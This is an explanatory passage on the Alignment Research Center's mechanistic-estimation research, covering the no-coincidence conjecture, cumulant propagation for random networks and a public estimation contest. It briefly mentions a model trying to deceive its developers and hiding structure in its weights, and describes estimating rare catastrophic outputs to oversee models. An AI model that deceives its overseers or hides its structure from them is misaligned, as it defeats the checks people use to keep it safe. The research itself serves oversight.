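AI systems may not solve the *AlgZoo* challenge as soon as their skill at technical problems with checkable answers suggests, because a computer can check only some of its requirements. It can easily check an estimator's error and use of compute, but not whether the estimator is mechanistic, because that word still has only an informal definition. Without this condition, one could pass the test with no insight into the network. For example, quasi-Monte Carlo methods often beat random sampling by spreading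 their test inputs more evenly, but they still only extrapolate from the inputs they have tried.

ARC looked for a formal substitute for the missing definition. It conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats random sampling by at least a small margin, which would have let AI systems search for estimators with that property. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample after ARC had spent about a person-year on the idea. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, but it means that, for now, a person has to judge whether a proposed solution to the *AlgZoo* challenge explains anything.

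The 432-weight network is also an early test of Christiano's riskier assumption, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Gradient descent found the network's weights, and months of human analysis have not explained them. The comparison is not quite fair, because people have had to look for the explanation largely by hand. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano draws hope from mathematics, where people both discover and explain phenomena by hand. ARC describes its work on the three networks as fairly traditional interpretability, done mainly as a warm-up for an automated method.

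## Random reversible circuits: does every surprising pattern have a short explanation?

ARC keeps looking for an explanation of the 432-weight network because it believes one exists. It bases this belief on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle: whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC adds that the reason is not much longer than the statement it explains, when written in a suitable formal language.

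Gowers wanted to explain why mathematicians believe things they cannot prove, such as that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. Suppose 11% of the first million digits were 3s. That would be 10,000 more than expected, when chance typically produces a deviation of about 300. Someone reasoning by induction would expect the excess to continue. The no-coincidence principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which may or may not imply that it will continue. If the excess continued forever for no reason, the inductive prediction would be correct and the principle would be false.

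### A property that chance should never produce

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map each string of bits to a string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. His circuits have 3n wires, each carrying one bit. A random circuit has n² layers of n gates, with the wires assigned to gates at random. Each gate takes three bits and applies a random permutation of their eight possible values, chosen from the 8! = 40,320 permutations.

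The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 20, the circuit handles 60 bits, and about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has about a one in a million chance (2⁻²⁰) of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we expect about a million violations of P. The probability of no violations is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 20 is a decimal with about 455,000 zeros after the point. The number of different circuits of this size that Neyman's recipe can produce has only about 70,000 digits, so we would not expect even one of them to have the property by chance.

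Some reversible circuits do have it. If a circuit simply flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. This circuit has an obvious structure that explains the property, and Neyman's conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure of this kind. More exactly, there is a fast program, the verifier, that reads a circuit together with an advice string and meets two conditions:

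- For every circuit with property P, some advice string of moderate length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, and "moderate" means the same for the length of the advice. The limit on running time rules out trying every input, since the number of inputs grows exponentially.

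The verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Then there are only 2ⁿ different cases for the last n output bits, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being all zeros, so about 1/e, or 37%, of such circuits have the property. The verifier has to accept these, and it probably cannot distinguish them from the other 63%, so it has to accept the others too.

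ARC chose this property after simpler ones failed, starting with the one from the Boolean circuit example, that the output is always TRUE. Ordinary deep random circuits often have constant outputs, so an output that is always TRUE is not much of a coincidence. A verifier could also check that property without any advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output was TRUE. A reversible circuit cannot have a constant output, and a violation of P turns up only about once in 2ⁿ random attempts, so sampling quickly becomes useless as n grows.

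ARC has proved a version of the principle for one simpler problem. A random graph on three groups of 10,000 points, in which each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability 1/100, has about a million triangles, give or take two thousand. Graphs with far more triangles, upwards of ten million, have a structure that a verifier given suitable advice can confirm in less time than it takes to count the triangles. ARC considered this setting too simple to be very informative about the general principle and moved on to circuits.

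### Why 99% of circuits

A single counterexample shows that a circuit lacks property P, but showing that a circuit has P requires ruling out counterexamples among all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros.

Computer scientists describe this asymmetry using two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and coNP. In NP, every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP, every "no" has one. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same, but most experts think they differ.

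Neyman shows that deciding whether a circuit has property P is as hard as any question in coNP. The proof turns any logical formula with n variables into a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. If x makes the formula true, the circuit changes nothing. Otherwise it flips every bit of z. An input in which z is all zeros keeps them only if x makes the formula true, so the circuit has property P exactly when no x makes the formula true. A verifier that never made a mistake could therefore check short proofs that no x makes a formula true, and NP would equal coNP.

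ARC also thinks that NP and coNP differ, so it cannot ask for a perfect verifier. Requiring only 99% makes the task much easier, because nearly all random objects look random in every simple respect. For example, a long random bit string almost always contains between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros. The verifier can accept a circuit because its mix of gates is unusual, without checking whether this leads to property P.

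The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that ARC generated small random circuits with property P and could immediately see why each one had it. But structure is easier to spot in a small circuit, and Neyman acknowledges that the question remains open for large ones. According to ARC's replies in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

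ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that seems to work, but its advice might not be an explanation in any ordinary sense, because the conjecture requires only that the verifier accepts the right circuits.

### What counts as random for a neural network

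Before we can call a network's behaviour surprising, we need to know how a network without special structure behaves. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) studied when networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as a random function would.

The answer depends on the activation function, σ, which each neuron applies to the sum it receives. Take two inputs, and let k be the correlation between the sums they produce in one layer. If the network is very wide, the correlation in the next layer is

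C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where E means the average, z is a standard normal variable, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation k. For two uncorrelated inputs this equals E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²], which is zero only if σ averages zero. Otherwise even unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer.

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation between different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and averages zero over standard normal inputs. The S-shaped function tanh qualifies. ReLU and its smoothed version, GELU, do not, because their averages are not zero (ReLU's is about 0.399). Subtracting its average makes either function qualify.

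By the formula, if two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, ReLU raises it to 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and it eventually approaches 1. If 0.399 is subtracted from each ReLU output, the correlation instead falls to 0.43 and then 0.36, and approaches zero. Without the subtraction, a deep ReLU network with random weights therefore gives almost the same output for every input of the same size, so its similar outputs on a million such inputs have one shared explanation.

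The result relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with depth. The remaining dependence between outputs is also larger than in random reversible circuits. This is a problem for the no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns exponentially many outputs at once.

Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The property is that no input makes every output negative. They take no position on whether this version is true, but the property as they word it is not rare. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs makes every output negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none, and no verifier can accept all of those while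 rejecting 99% of random networks. If a violation required only half of the outputs to be negative, violations would be far more common and the property would be as rare as intended.

### The Hadamard conjecture

The Hadamard conjecture may be the most awkward case for the principle within mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Its order, the number of rows, must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4.

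Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe this conjecture, but former ARC researcher David Matolcsi writes that ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi calls this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

The conjecture was still open in October 2026, but the evidence for it had grown. For about twenty years, the smallest order without a known matrix was 668. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and two collaborators, working with Claude, announced matrices for that order and for the 11 others still missing below 2,000. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues checked all 12 in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (2026) and listed 95 orders up to 10,000 that remain open, the smallest being 2,396.

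The presumption of independence gives no clear reason to believe the conjecture. Two random rows of length 668 agree in exactly half their positions about 3% of the time, and a 668-by-668 grid has 222,778 pairs of rows. If we treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of order 668 is essentially zero, even after allowing for the enormous number of possible grids.

We get a different answer if we consider only grids with a particular structure. All twelve new matrices use a known design built from four blocks, in some cases with a border added. In the simplest version, each row of a block is the previous row shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole block. For order 668, this leaves 668 signs to choose and 83 conditions to satisfy. Each condition holds by chance about one time in 16, so the expected number of solutions is about 2³³⁴. But the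 conditions become harder to satisfy as the blocks grow, and by the same calculation, solutions should run out above order 160,000. This gives a reason to expect matrices at the orders people have searched, but not at every multiple of 4.

Finding the matrices has not provided the missing explanation. Alpöge's group published them without describing its method. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, points out that anyone can check such a matrix with a few lines of code, but having one is almost no help in finding another. Egan and colleagues later worked out the design. They count 29 orders up to 10,000 for which no general construction works and the only known matrices come from computer searches.

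Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle dubious, though somewhat plausible, even within mathematics. ARC researchers looked at many famous theorems and nearly always found a simple heuristic explanation, as they had for twin primes. Matolcsi was not convinced in two cases, the Basel problem (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6) and Jacobi's formula for the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of four squares. The simplest explanations of these facts may be longer than the facts themselves, but nobody can measure the length of an explanation without a formal language for writing it.

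A commenter on Neyman's post objected more broadly that most mathematical facts are arbitrary, like the short, true statements that Kurt Gödel showed have only absurdly long proofs. For example, a simple program may stop after exactly 100 steps, and there may be no better explanation than that this is what happens when it runs.

Hilton replied that such facts are not surprising enough to need a reason. If it takes 10 bits to specify a program, there are about 1,000 such programs, and something that happens to 1% of programs should happen to about ten of them. The principle applies only to patterns, such as property P, that are far too unlikely for the number of candidates to explain. The commenter answered that any formal system for heuristic arguments would have blind spots, just as proof systems do. This objection is harder to dismiss, because the conjecture requires a single verifier that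 recognises every kind of structure that leads to P.

### Explanations that exist but stay hidden

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that suitable advice exists, and finding it could still be impractical. Program obfuscation shows how hard finding it can be. An obfuscator makes a program's code extremely hard to understand without changing its behavior.

Suppose someone obfuscates the circuit that flips every bit. The new circuit still has property P, and the original circuit plus a record of the obfuscator's random choices is a short explanation of why. A verifier could repeat the obfuscation, confirm that it produces the same gates, and see that the original flips every bit. Someone who has only the finished gates may have no practical way to recover that explanation.

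Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that most cryptographers believe a strong form of program obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which of them the obfuscated code came from. A network's weights could in principle hide its structure in the same way, which would make studying the finished weights hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record structure as it enters the weights during training, much as one might record the steps an obfuscator takes.

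This argument is about the worst case and does not show that ordinary training hides structure so thoroughly. ARC takes the worst case seriously because it wants methods that work even on a model trying to deceive its developers.

However, a record of training is not always a useful explanation. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned only by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. This description is very short, but using it means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that good advice might include a series of programs that produce the same network, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

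## Wide random networks: estimating average output without sampling

The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether explanations exist, and nobody has a good way to test it on large circuits. In 2025 ARC adopted a testable goal, which was to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same compute. Neyman and colleagues write that ARC previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. Surprise accounting had not provided one, because its totals depend on the choice of reference class. In contrast, anyone can measure an estimator's error and count its operations.

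The new goal also has a practical use. Suppose a catastrophe detector reads each output of a model and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output is then the probability of a catastrophe, and developers could train the model to lower it. When catastrophes are rare, sampling needs a very large number of outputs to estimate this average.

Neyman and colleagues give an example in which the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each of which is true for one input in a million. If we can tell from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

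### The matching sampling principle

Estimating a network's average output by running it on N random inputs gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC writes the error tolerance as ε, where ε² = 1/N, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator, G, that can compete with this. For any weights θ, there should be some advice π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights, with which G meets three conditions at every tolerance:

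- Its running time is at most proportional to that of 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its mean squared error is no larger than that of sampling.
- It is mechanistic.

As it stands, the principle has a loophole, because the advice could simply state the network's average output. ARC closes it by splitting the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The advice is fixed first. Then a context is drawn at random, and G has to estimate the network's average output over x for that context. The condition on accuracy becomes

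E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where M_θ is the network and E and Var are the average and the variance over the variable in the subscript. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, each with its own answer. No advice of the permitted length could list them all, so it has to describe something about the network that helps with most of them.

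Sampling is hard to beat because a random sample is nearly always representative. Neyman and colleagues use a Boolean circuit with 100 inputs to explain why they still expect a mechanistic estimator to match sampling. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference too large to be due to chance. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs.

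Several gates may use the same inputs, which makes them correlated. The advice can include this fact, and the estimator can then calculate the effect without running the circuit. Alternatively, only the first ten inputs may affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 settings happen to give TRUE. There is no reason for the 49%, so the advice includes only the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter. The estimator then runs the circuit on all 1,024 settings and gets the exact answer.

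If it has time to check only 512 settings, it assumes that half of the rest give TRUE. When the 1,024 outputs are like independent coin flips, its mean squared error is about a quarter of that of sampling with 512 runs. This advantage is modest, which is why the general principle requires only that the method match sampling. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

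Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their intuition for it is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. The conjecture would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

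### What counts as mechanistic

The principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. Without the mechanistic condition, the principle would be trivial, because sampling meets the other two conditions.

Roughly, Neyman and colleagues call an estimator mechanistic if it deduces the network's average output from the network's structure and so finds the reason for that average. Sampling can show that there must be a reason without finding it. A mechanistic estimator may run the network on particular inputs, as in Winer's example of counting prime factors, but each result counts only for the input tested. ARC believes that if a network always outputs 1, a short explanation of this exists. The estimator needs somebody to supply that explanation, because it cannot conclude from a hundred tests that the output is always 1.

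As a rule of thumb, an estimator is mechanistic if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. ARC concedes that the rule isn't entirely correct, and entries to its contest later showed one way it fails.

The principle also guarantees only that good advice exists. A version that ARC calls "train and explain" adds a program that follows the network's training and writes the advice as it goes, in time at most proportional to that of training. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. ARC's Mike Winer describes the estimator as the middle of a longer process. ARC would detect structure as training adds it, convert it into advice, use the advice to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

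The estimator does not have to verify its advice. Suppose a training procedure tries many random weight settings and keeps one with an unusually high average output. Nothing in the network's structure explains the high average. The advice can only be a statement that the weights were selected this way, and the estimator has to accept it. False advice could therefore skew its estimate, much as cherry-picked arguments can skew a heuristic estimator's. The "train and explain" version reduces this risk because the advice has to come from a specified program and the estimates have to be accurate on average over training runs.

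### Problems that need no advice

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with problems in which everything is random. The whole network, or whatever takes its place, is then part of the context, and there is no structure for advice to describe. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods for three such problems, each of which involves estimating either how often many random conditions all hold at once or the sum of many random products.

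A half-space is everything on one side of a plane through the origin. If we draw k half-spaces at random, the presumption of independence estimates that 1/2ᵏ of all directions lie inside every one of them. The actual share depends on the angles between the planes. For example, if we draw an arrow pointing straight into each of two half-spaces from its plane, and the arrows are 60 degrees apart, the half-spaces share a third of all directions instead of a quarter.

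ARC's estimator starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies in one half-space at a time. After each multiplication, it approximates the result with a low-degree polynomial. ARC calls this pattern deduction–projection. A deduction step carries out part of the calculation exactly, and a projection step simplifies the result so that it doesn't grow exponentially.

The same pattern works for random 3-SAT, the problem of counting the settings of TRUE/FALSE variables that satisfy k random conditions of the form "x or y or not z". Each condition rules out one setting in eight, so under the presumption of independence, an estimated (7/8)ᵏ of all settings satisfy every condition. The estimator then corrects this figure for variables that appear in several conditions.

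For half-spaces and 3-SAT, ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They trail sampling by a wider margin on random permanents. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of the products from every way of choosing exactly one number from each row and column.

For some problems, ARC can do slightly better than sampling. Sampling's mean squared error after n runs is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over n = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. Hilton and colleagues found mechanistic estimators for which this sum, the cumulative squared error, is finite. One of them estimates the share of variable settings that satisfy a random formula like those in 3-SAT. ARC had hoped to prove that this small improvement was possible for every problem, until an OpenAI model found the counterexample.

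### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), neural networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons, and n outputs. Wu and colleagues draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training ReLU networks. The inputs are independent standard normal variables. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the weights of one particular network.

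Someone who knew only how the weights were drawn would have to estimate zero for every output, since positive and negative weights are equally likely. Any better estimate has to use the actual weights. Most theory of wide random networks averages over the weights, so it doesn't solve this problem.

The estimator uses cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed in 2022. It carries a statistical summary of the activations from layer to layer and never runs the network on an input.

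#### Cumulants

The summary consists of cumulants, written κ. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its average, and the second-order cumulant of two variables is their covariance. (The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance.) For two variables,

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y).

A third-order cumulant is what remains of the average product of three variables once we have accounted for their averages and covariances:

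E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

For example, let X and Y be independent and each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z = XY. All three averages are zero and no two of the variables are correlated, but XYZ always equals 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1. It reflects a relationship among the three variables that does not appear in any pair. For normally distributed variables, all cumulants of third and higher order are zero, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

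The input is easy to summarise. Every average is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.

#### The matrix step

Each layer first multiplies its incoming numbers by weights and adds them up, so that zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. Cumulants pass through this step exactly:

κ(zᵢ) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ κ(xⱼ)

κ(zᵢ, zₖ) = Σⱼ Σₗ Wᵢⱼ Wₖₗ κ(xⱼ, xₗ)

A third-order cumulant needs three copies of the weights, and so on. Suppose z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two of the inputs. Both sums have variance 1 (for z₂, 0.25 + 0.75), so their covariance of 0.5 is also their correlation.

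#### The activation step

ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. This changes the shape of the distribution, so the new cumulants no longer follow from simple addition. To calculate them, the estimator writes ReLU as a combination of Hermite polynomials, which begin

He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

These polynomials are convenient because they are uncorrelated with each other when z is a standard normal variable. The Hermite coefficient aₖ is the average of ReLU(z) × Heₖ(z), so a₀ is the average output of the ReLU. The coefficients a₀ to a₄ are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399.

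For two standard normal variables with correlation r, the average of Heₖ(z₁) × Heₖ(z₂) is k! × rᵏ, and products of two different Hermite polynomials average zero. The covariance after ReLU is therefore

Cov[ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)] = a₁²r + a₂²r²/2! + a₃²r³/3! + a₄²r⁴/4! + …

For our pair, r is 0.5. The first term is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The second is 0.159/2 × 0.25 = 0.0199, the third is zero, and the fourth is 0.0004. The four terms add up to 0.1453, which matches the exact covariance to four decimal places.

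The next table compares this pair with two different neurons whose correlation is 1/16, a typical value at width 256, and with a neuron paired with itself, whose correlation is 1.

| Term | r = 0.5 | r = 1/16 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1250 | 0.01563 | 0.2500 |
| Second | 0.0199 | 0.00031 | 0.0796 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.0004 | 0.0000001 | 0.0066 |
| Sum of these terms | 0.1453 | 0.01594 | 0.3362 |
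| Exact value | 0.1453 | 0.01594 | 0.3408 |

For two different neurons, the first term is within 2% of the exact value. The correlation between different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the approximation improves as the network gets wider. But for a neuron's own variance, the first term is 27% too low, and widening the network does not help, because a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1.

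Wu and colleagues solve this problem with power cumulants, which treat powers of a single activation separately. To find the variance of a ReLU output, the estimator calculates the average of the output's square directly. For a standard normal input, this average is 0.5, and subtracting the square of the average output (0.159) gives the exact variance, 0.341. The estimator still uses the short series for pairs of different neurons.

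The sums entering later layers are not exactly normal, so a longer version of the formula adds corrections from third- and higher-order cumulants.

#### Truncation

There are about n² covariances, n³ third-order cumulants and n⁴ fourth-order ones, so the estimator can't track cumulants of every order. It tracks them up to a chosen order K and sets nearly all higher ones to zero. This applies the presumption of independence again, by treating relationships among more than K activations as absent.

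When K is odd, the estimator also keeps one number from the next order up. If K is 1, this is the sum of all the variances in a layer. Without it, the estimator would track the average of each ReLU's input but not its variance, and the ReLU's average output depends on both. A single total is enough because random weights mix the whole layer, which gives every neuron in the next layer roughly the same variance.

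After the last layer, the estimator returns the first-order cumulants as its estimates of the average outputs.

In the 2022 paper, setting an unknown correlation to zero could produce an impossible result, such as a negative average for a squared quantity. The method still has no general protection against this. For wide random networks, though, the error from the discarded terms is provably small.

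### Error and cost

Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. A basic version of the algorithm takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. From K = 3 upwards, a factorized version stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly and saves another factor of n without changing the estimate. To reach an error of 1/nᴷ, sampling needs about nᴷ runs of about n² operations each. Leaving out constant factors and the effect of depth, the costs are:

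| K | Mean squared error | Best version of the algorithm | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The guaranteed speed-up is a factor of n, less than the last two rows suggest, because the desired error can fall between two rows. For example, an error slightly below 1/n² requires K = 3, which takes about n³ operations, while sampling takes about n⁴.

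The guarantee requires the depth to stay fixed while the width grows, and the tolerated mean squared error to be of order 1/n² or smaller. For larger errors, the proof shows only that the algorithm matches sampling. The proof also assumes a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it to ReLU with more work. The bound is an average over networks, so it doesn't cover an unusual set of weights.

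No theorem of this kind tells us how wide a network has to be in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and compared the estimates with the averages of about 17 billion random runs. At width 256, the results depended strongly on depth:

- With 2 hidden layers, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000.
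- With 4 hidden layers, they won by a factor of around 10 to 100.
- With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

A factor of 100 means that sampling would need 100 times as much computation for the same error. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its test inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with depth L roughly as (L/n)ᴷ. If so, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 8 when K is 3 and by 16 when K is 4, so higher orders lose their advantage faster as depth increases. On narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse.

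These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the current code is often slower than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

Methods for passing averages and variances through a network are much older than this work. Frey and Hinton had formulas for ReLU in 1999, and in 2022 Fischer and colleagues used covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order and worked out which terms could safely be dropped. To check that these details mattered, they removed power cumulants and the extra number for odd K. The error then stopped falling with width, and the method no longer matched sampling on wide networks. ARC says it found the details only because it had made beating sampling its goal, which is some evidence that the new goal was useful.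 The 2022 version had looked reasonable, and there was little to show that it was wrong without a numerical target.

In the mechanistic distillation test described earlier, a student network of width 8 was trained to imitate a random network of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training was slightly more efficient because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The method is also weakest on very narrow networks like these, so the test shows that training with it is possible but not how well it would work at a useful size. Wu and colleagues found a larger advantage in estimating the probability of rare outputs, which the next section covers.

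### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC thought others could improve its method for deep networks, so in 2026 it launched the public White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants write a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs within a compute budget. The score is the mean squared error, reduced if the program uses less than the full budget, and lower scores are better.

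Any method is allowed, including sampling. Hilton and colleagues wrote that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists $50,000 in prizes for Phase 1 and $100,000 for Phase 2. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. For these prizes, ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque code optimised by a language model.

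#### Phase 1: sampling wins on deep networks

The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and variations of sampling tended to do best. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey, reports that the gain from using K = 3 in cumulant propagation fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the method also became unstable. With K = 4, it ran out of memory at depth 16 on a machine with 61.5 gigabytes. One entrant found that errors in the estimated averages pass from layer to layer without shrinking, so they accumulate across all 32 layers.

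The strongest published entries used the fact that doubling an input to these networks doubles the output. They could therefore average over input size exactly and test only different directions. Several teams used the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions instead of random ones. The set is based on a mathematical construction called a Kerdock code. Kellen Heraty proved that it is almost the best possible in an idealised model of infinitely wide networks, where no fixed set of that many directions, combined with non-negative weights, can reduce a standard measure of error by more than about 0.02%.

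These directions come from a formula, so the method needs no random sampling and could pass ARC's rule of thumb for mechanistic estimators. But it isn't mechanistic in the sense ARC intends because, like quasi-Monte Carlo, it only extrapolates from the inputs it evaluates.

One team, Team Puffi, entered methods of both kinds. In *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, the team presented a mechanistic estimator based on the ARC paper and admitted that the estimator did not score well. It scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times worse than the team's entry based on evenly spread directions, which scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. However, the mechanistic entry improved on ARC's method by replacing the full set of fourth-order cumulants with a compressed version. According to the *Technique census*, this reduced the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with K = 3.

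The team's better entry also used some mechanistic reasoning. It calculated the statistics of the first few layers from the weights, then used the difference between these and those estimated from its test directions to correct the final estimate. This reduced the error by about 18%.

#### Phase 2: wider and shallower networks

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made methods like cumulant propagation more competitive by making the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. The solo entrant 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* (2026) that a version of cumulant propagation with K = 3 scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. Its mean squared error was about 180 times lower than that of the covariance-only method ARC had supplied as an example.

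ARC's factorized algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the compute budget at this size. 504aldo reduced the compute needed by noticing that the ReLU step uses only two parts of the third-order cumulants: the skewness of each neuron's distribution and a table with one entry for each pair of neurons. The program still has to carry the rest of the third-order information forward, because later layers turn it into new entries in this table. When 504aldo discarded the contributions of earlier layers, the error rose sharply. But these contributions become simpler as they pass through more layers, so the program could store the older ones in compressed form.

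504aldo also found that part of the fourth-order information is nearly proportional to the covariances, with one multiplier for each layer. Using this pattern halved the error with almost no extra computation. The multipliers come from measurements on eight other networks, and 504aldo doesn't know why the pattern holds. By ARC's informal standard, this step isn't fully mechanistic, because it assumes that a new network resembles the eight measured ones. Another entrant tested the pattern in a different program and found that it didn't hold in deeper layers. 504aldo replied that the two of them had measured different quantities.

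504aldo's program clearly beat sampling but ranked only about tenth in September. The leading entry's score was about half as large, and 504aldo could not work out how that entry achieved it. The scores are provisional because submissions stayed open until 17 October.

#### The entrants' use of AI

Hilton and colleagues encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to find out how much AI could contribute to ARC's own research. 504aldo reports choosing the directions and running the experiments, while Claude wrote every line of the estimator. Another entrant wrote in the discussion of the *Technique census* that AI systems had done most of the work.

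A problem with a numerical score suits AI systems, but it also encourages cheating. ARC warned from the start that contestants could exploit its program for counting operations. In Phase 1, two entries had reported errors far lower than any published method could explain. Neither was on the leaderboard after the final rescoring, and their methods remain unexplained.

The contest gave ARC mixed evidence. It supports the proven claim that cumulant propagation beats sampling when networks are wide enough for their depth, and entrants extended the method to 16 layers. But the expectation that mechanistic methods would be best did not hold for the Phase 1 networks, at least with the methods people found in a few weeks. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic estimator can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

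### What a random network leaves out

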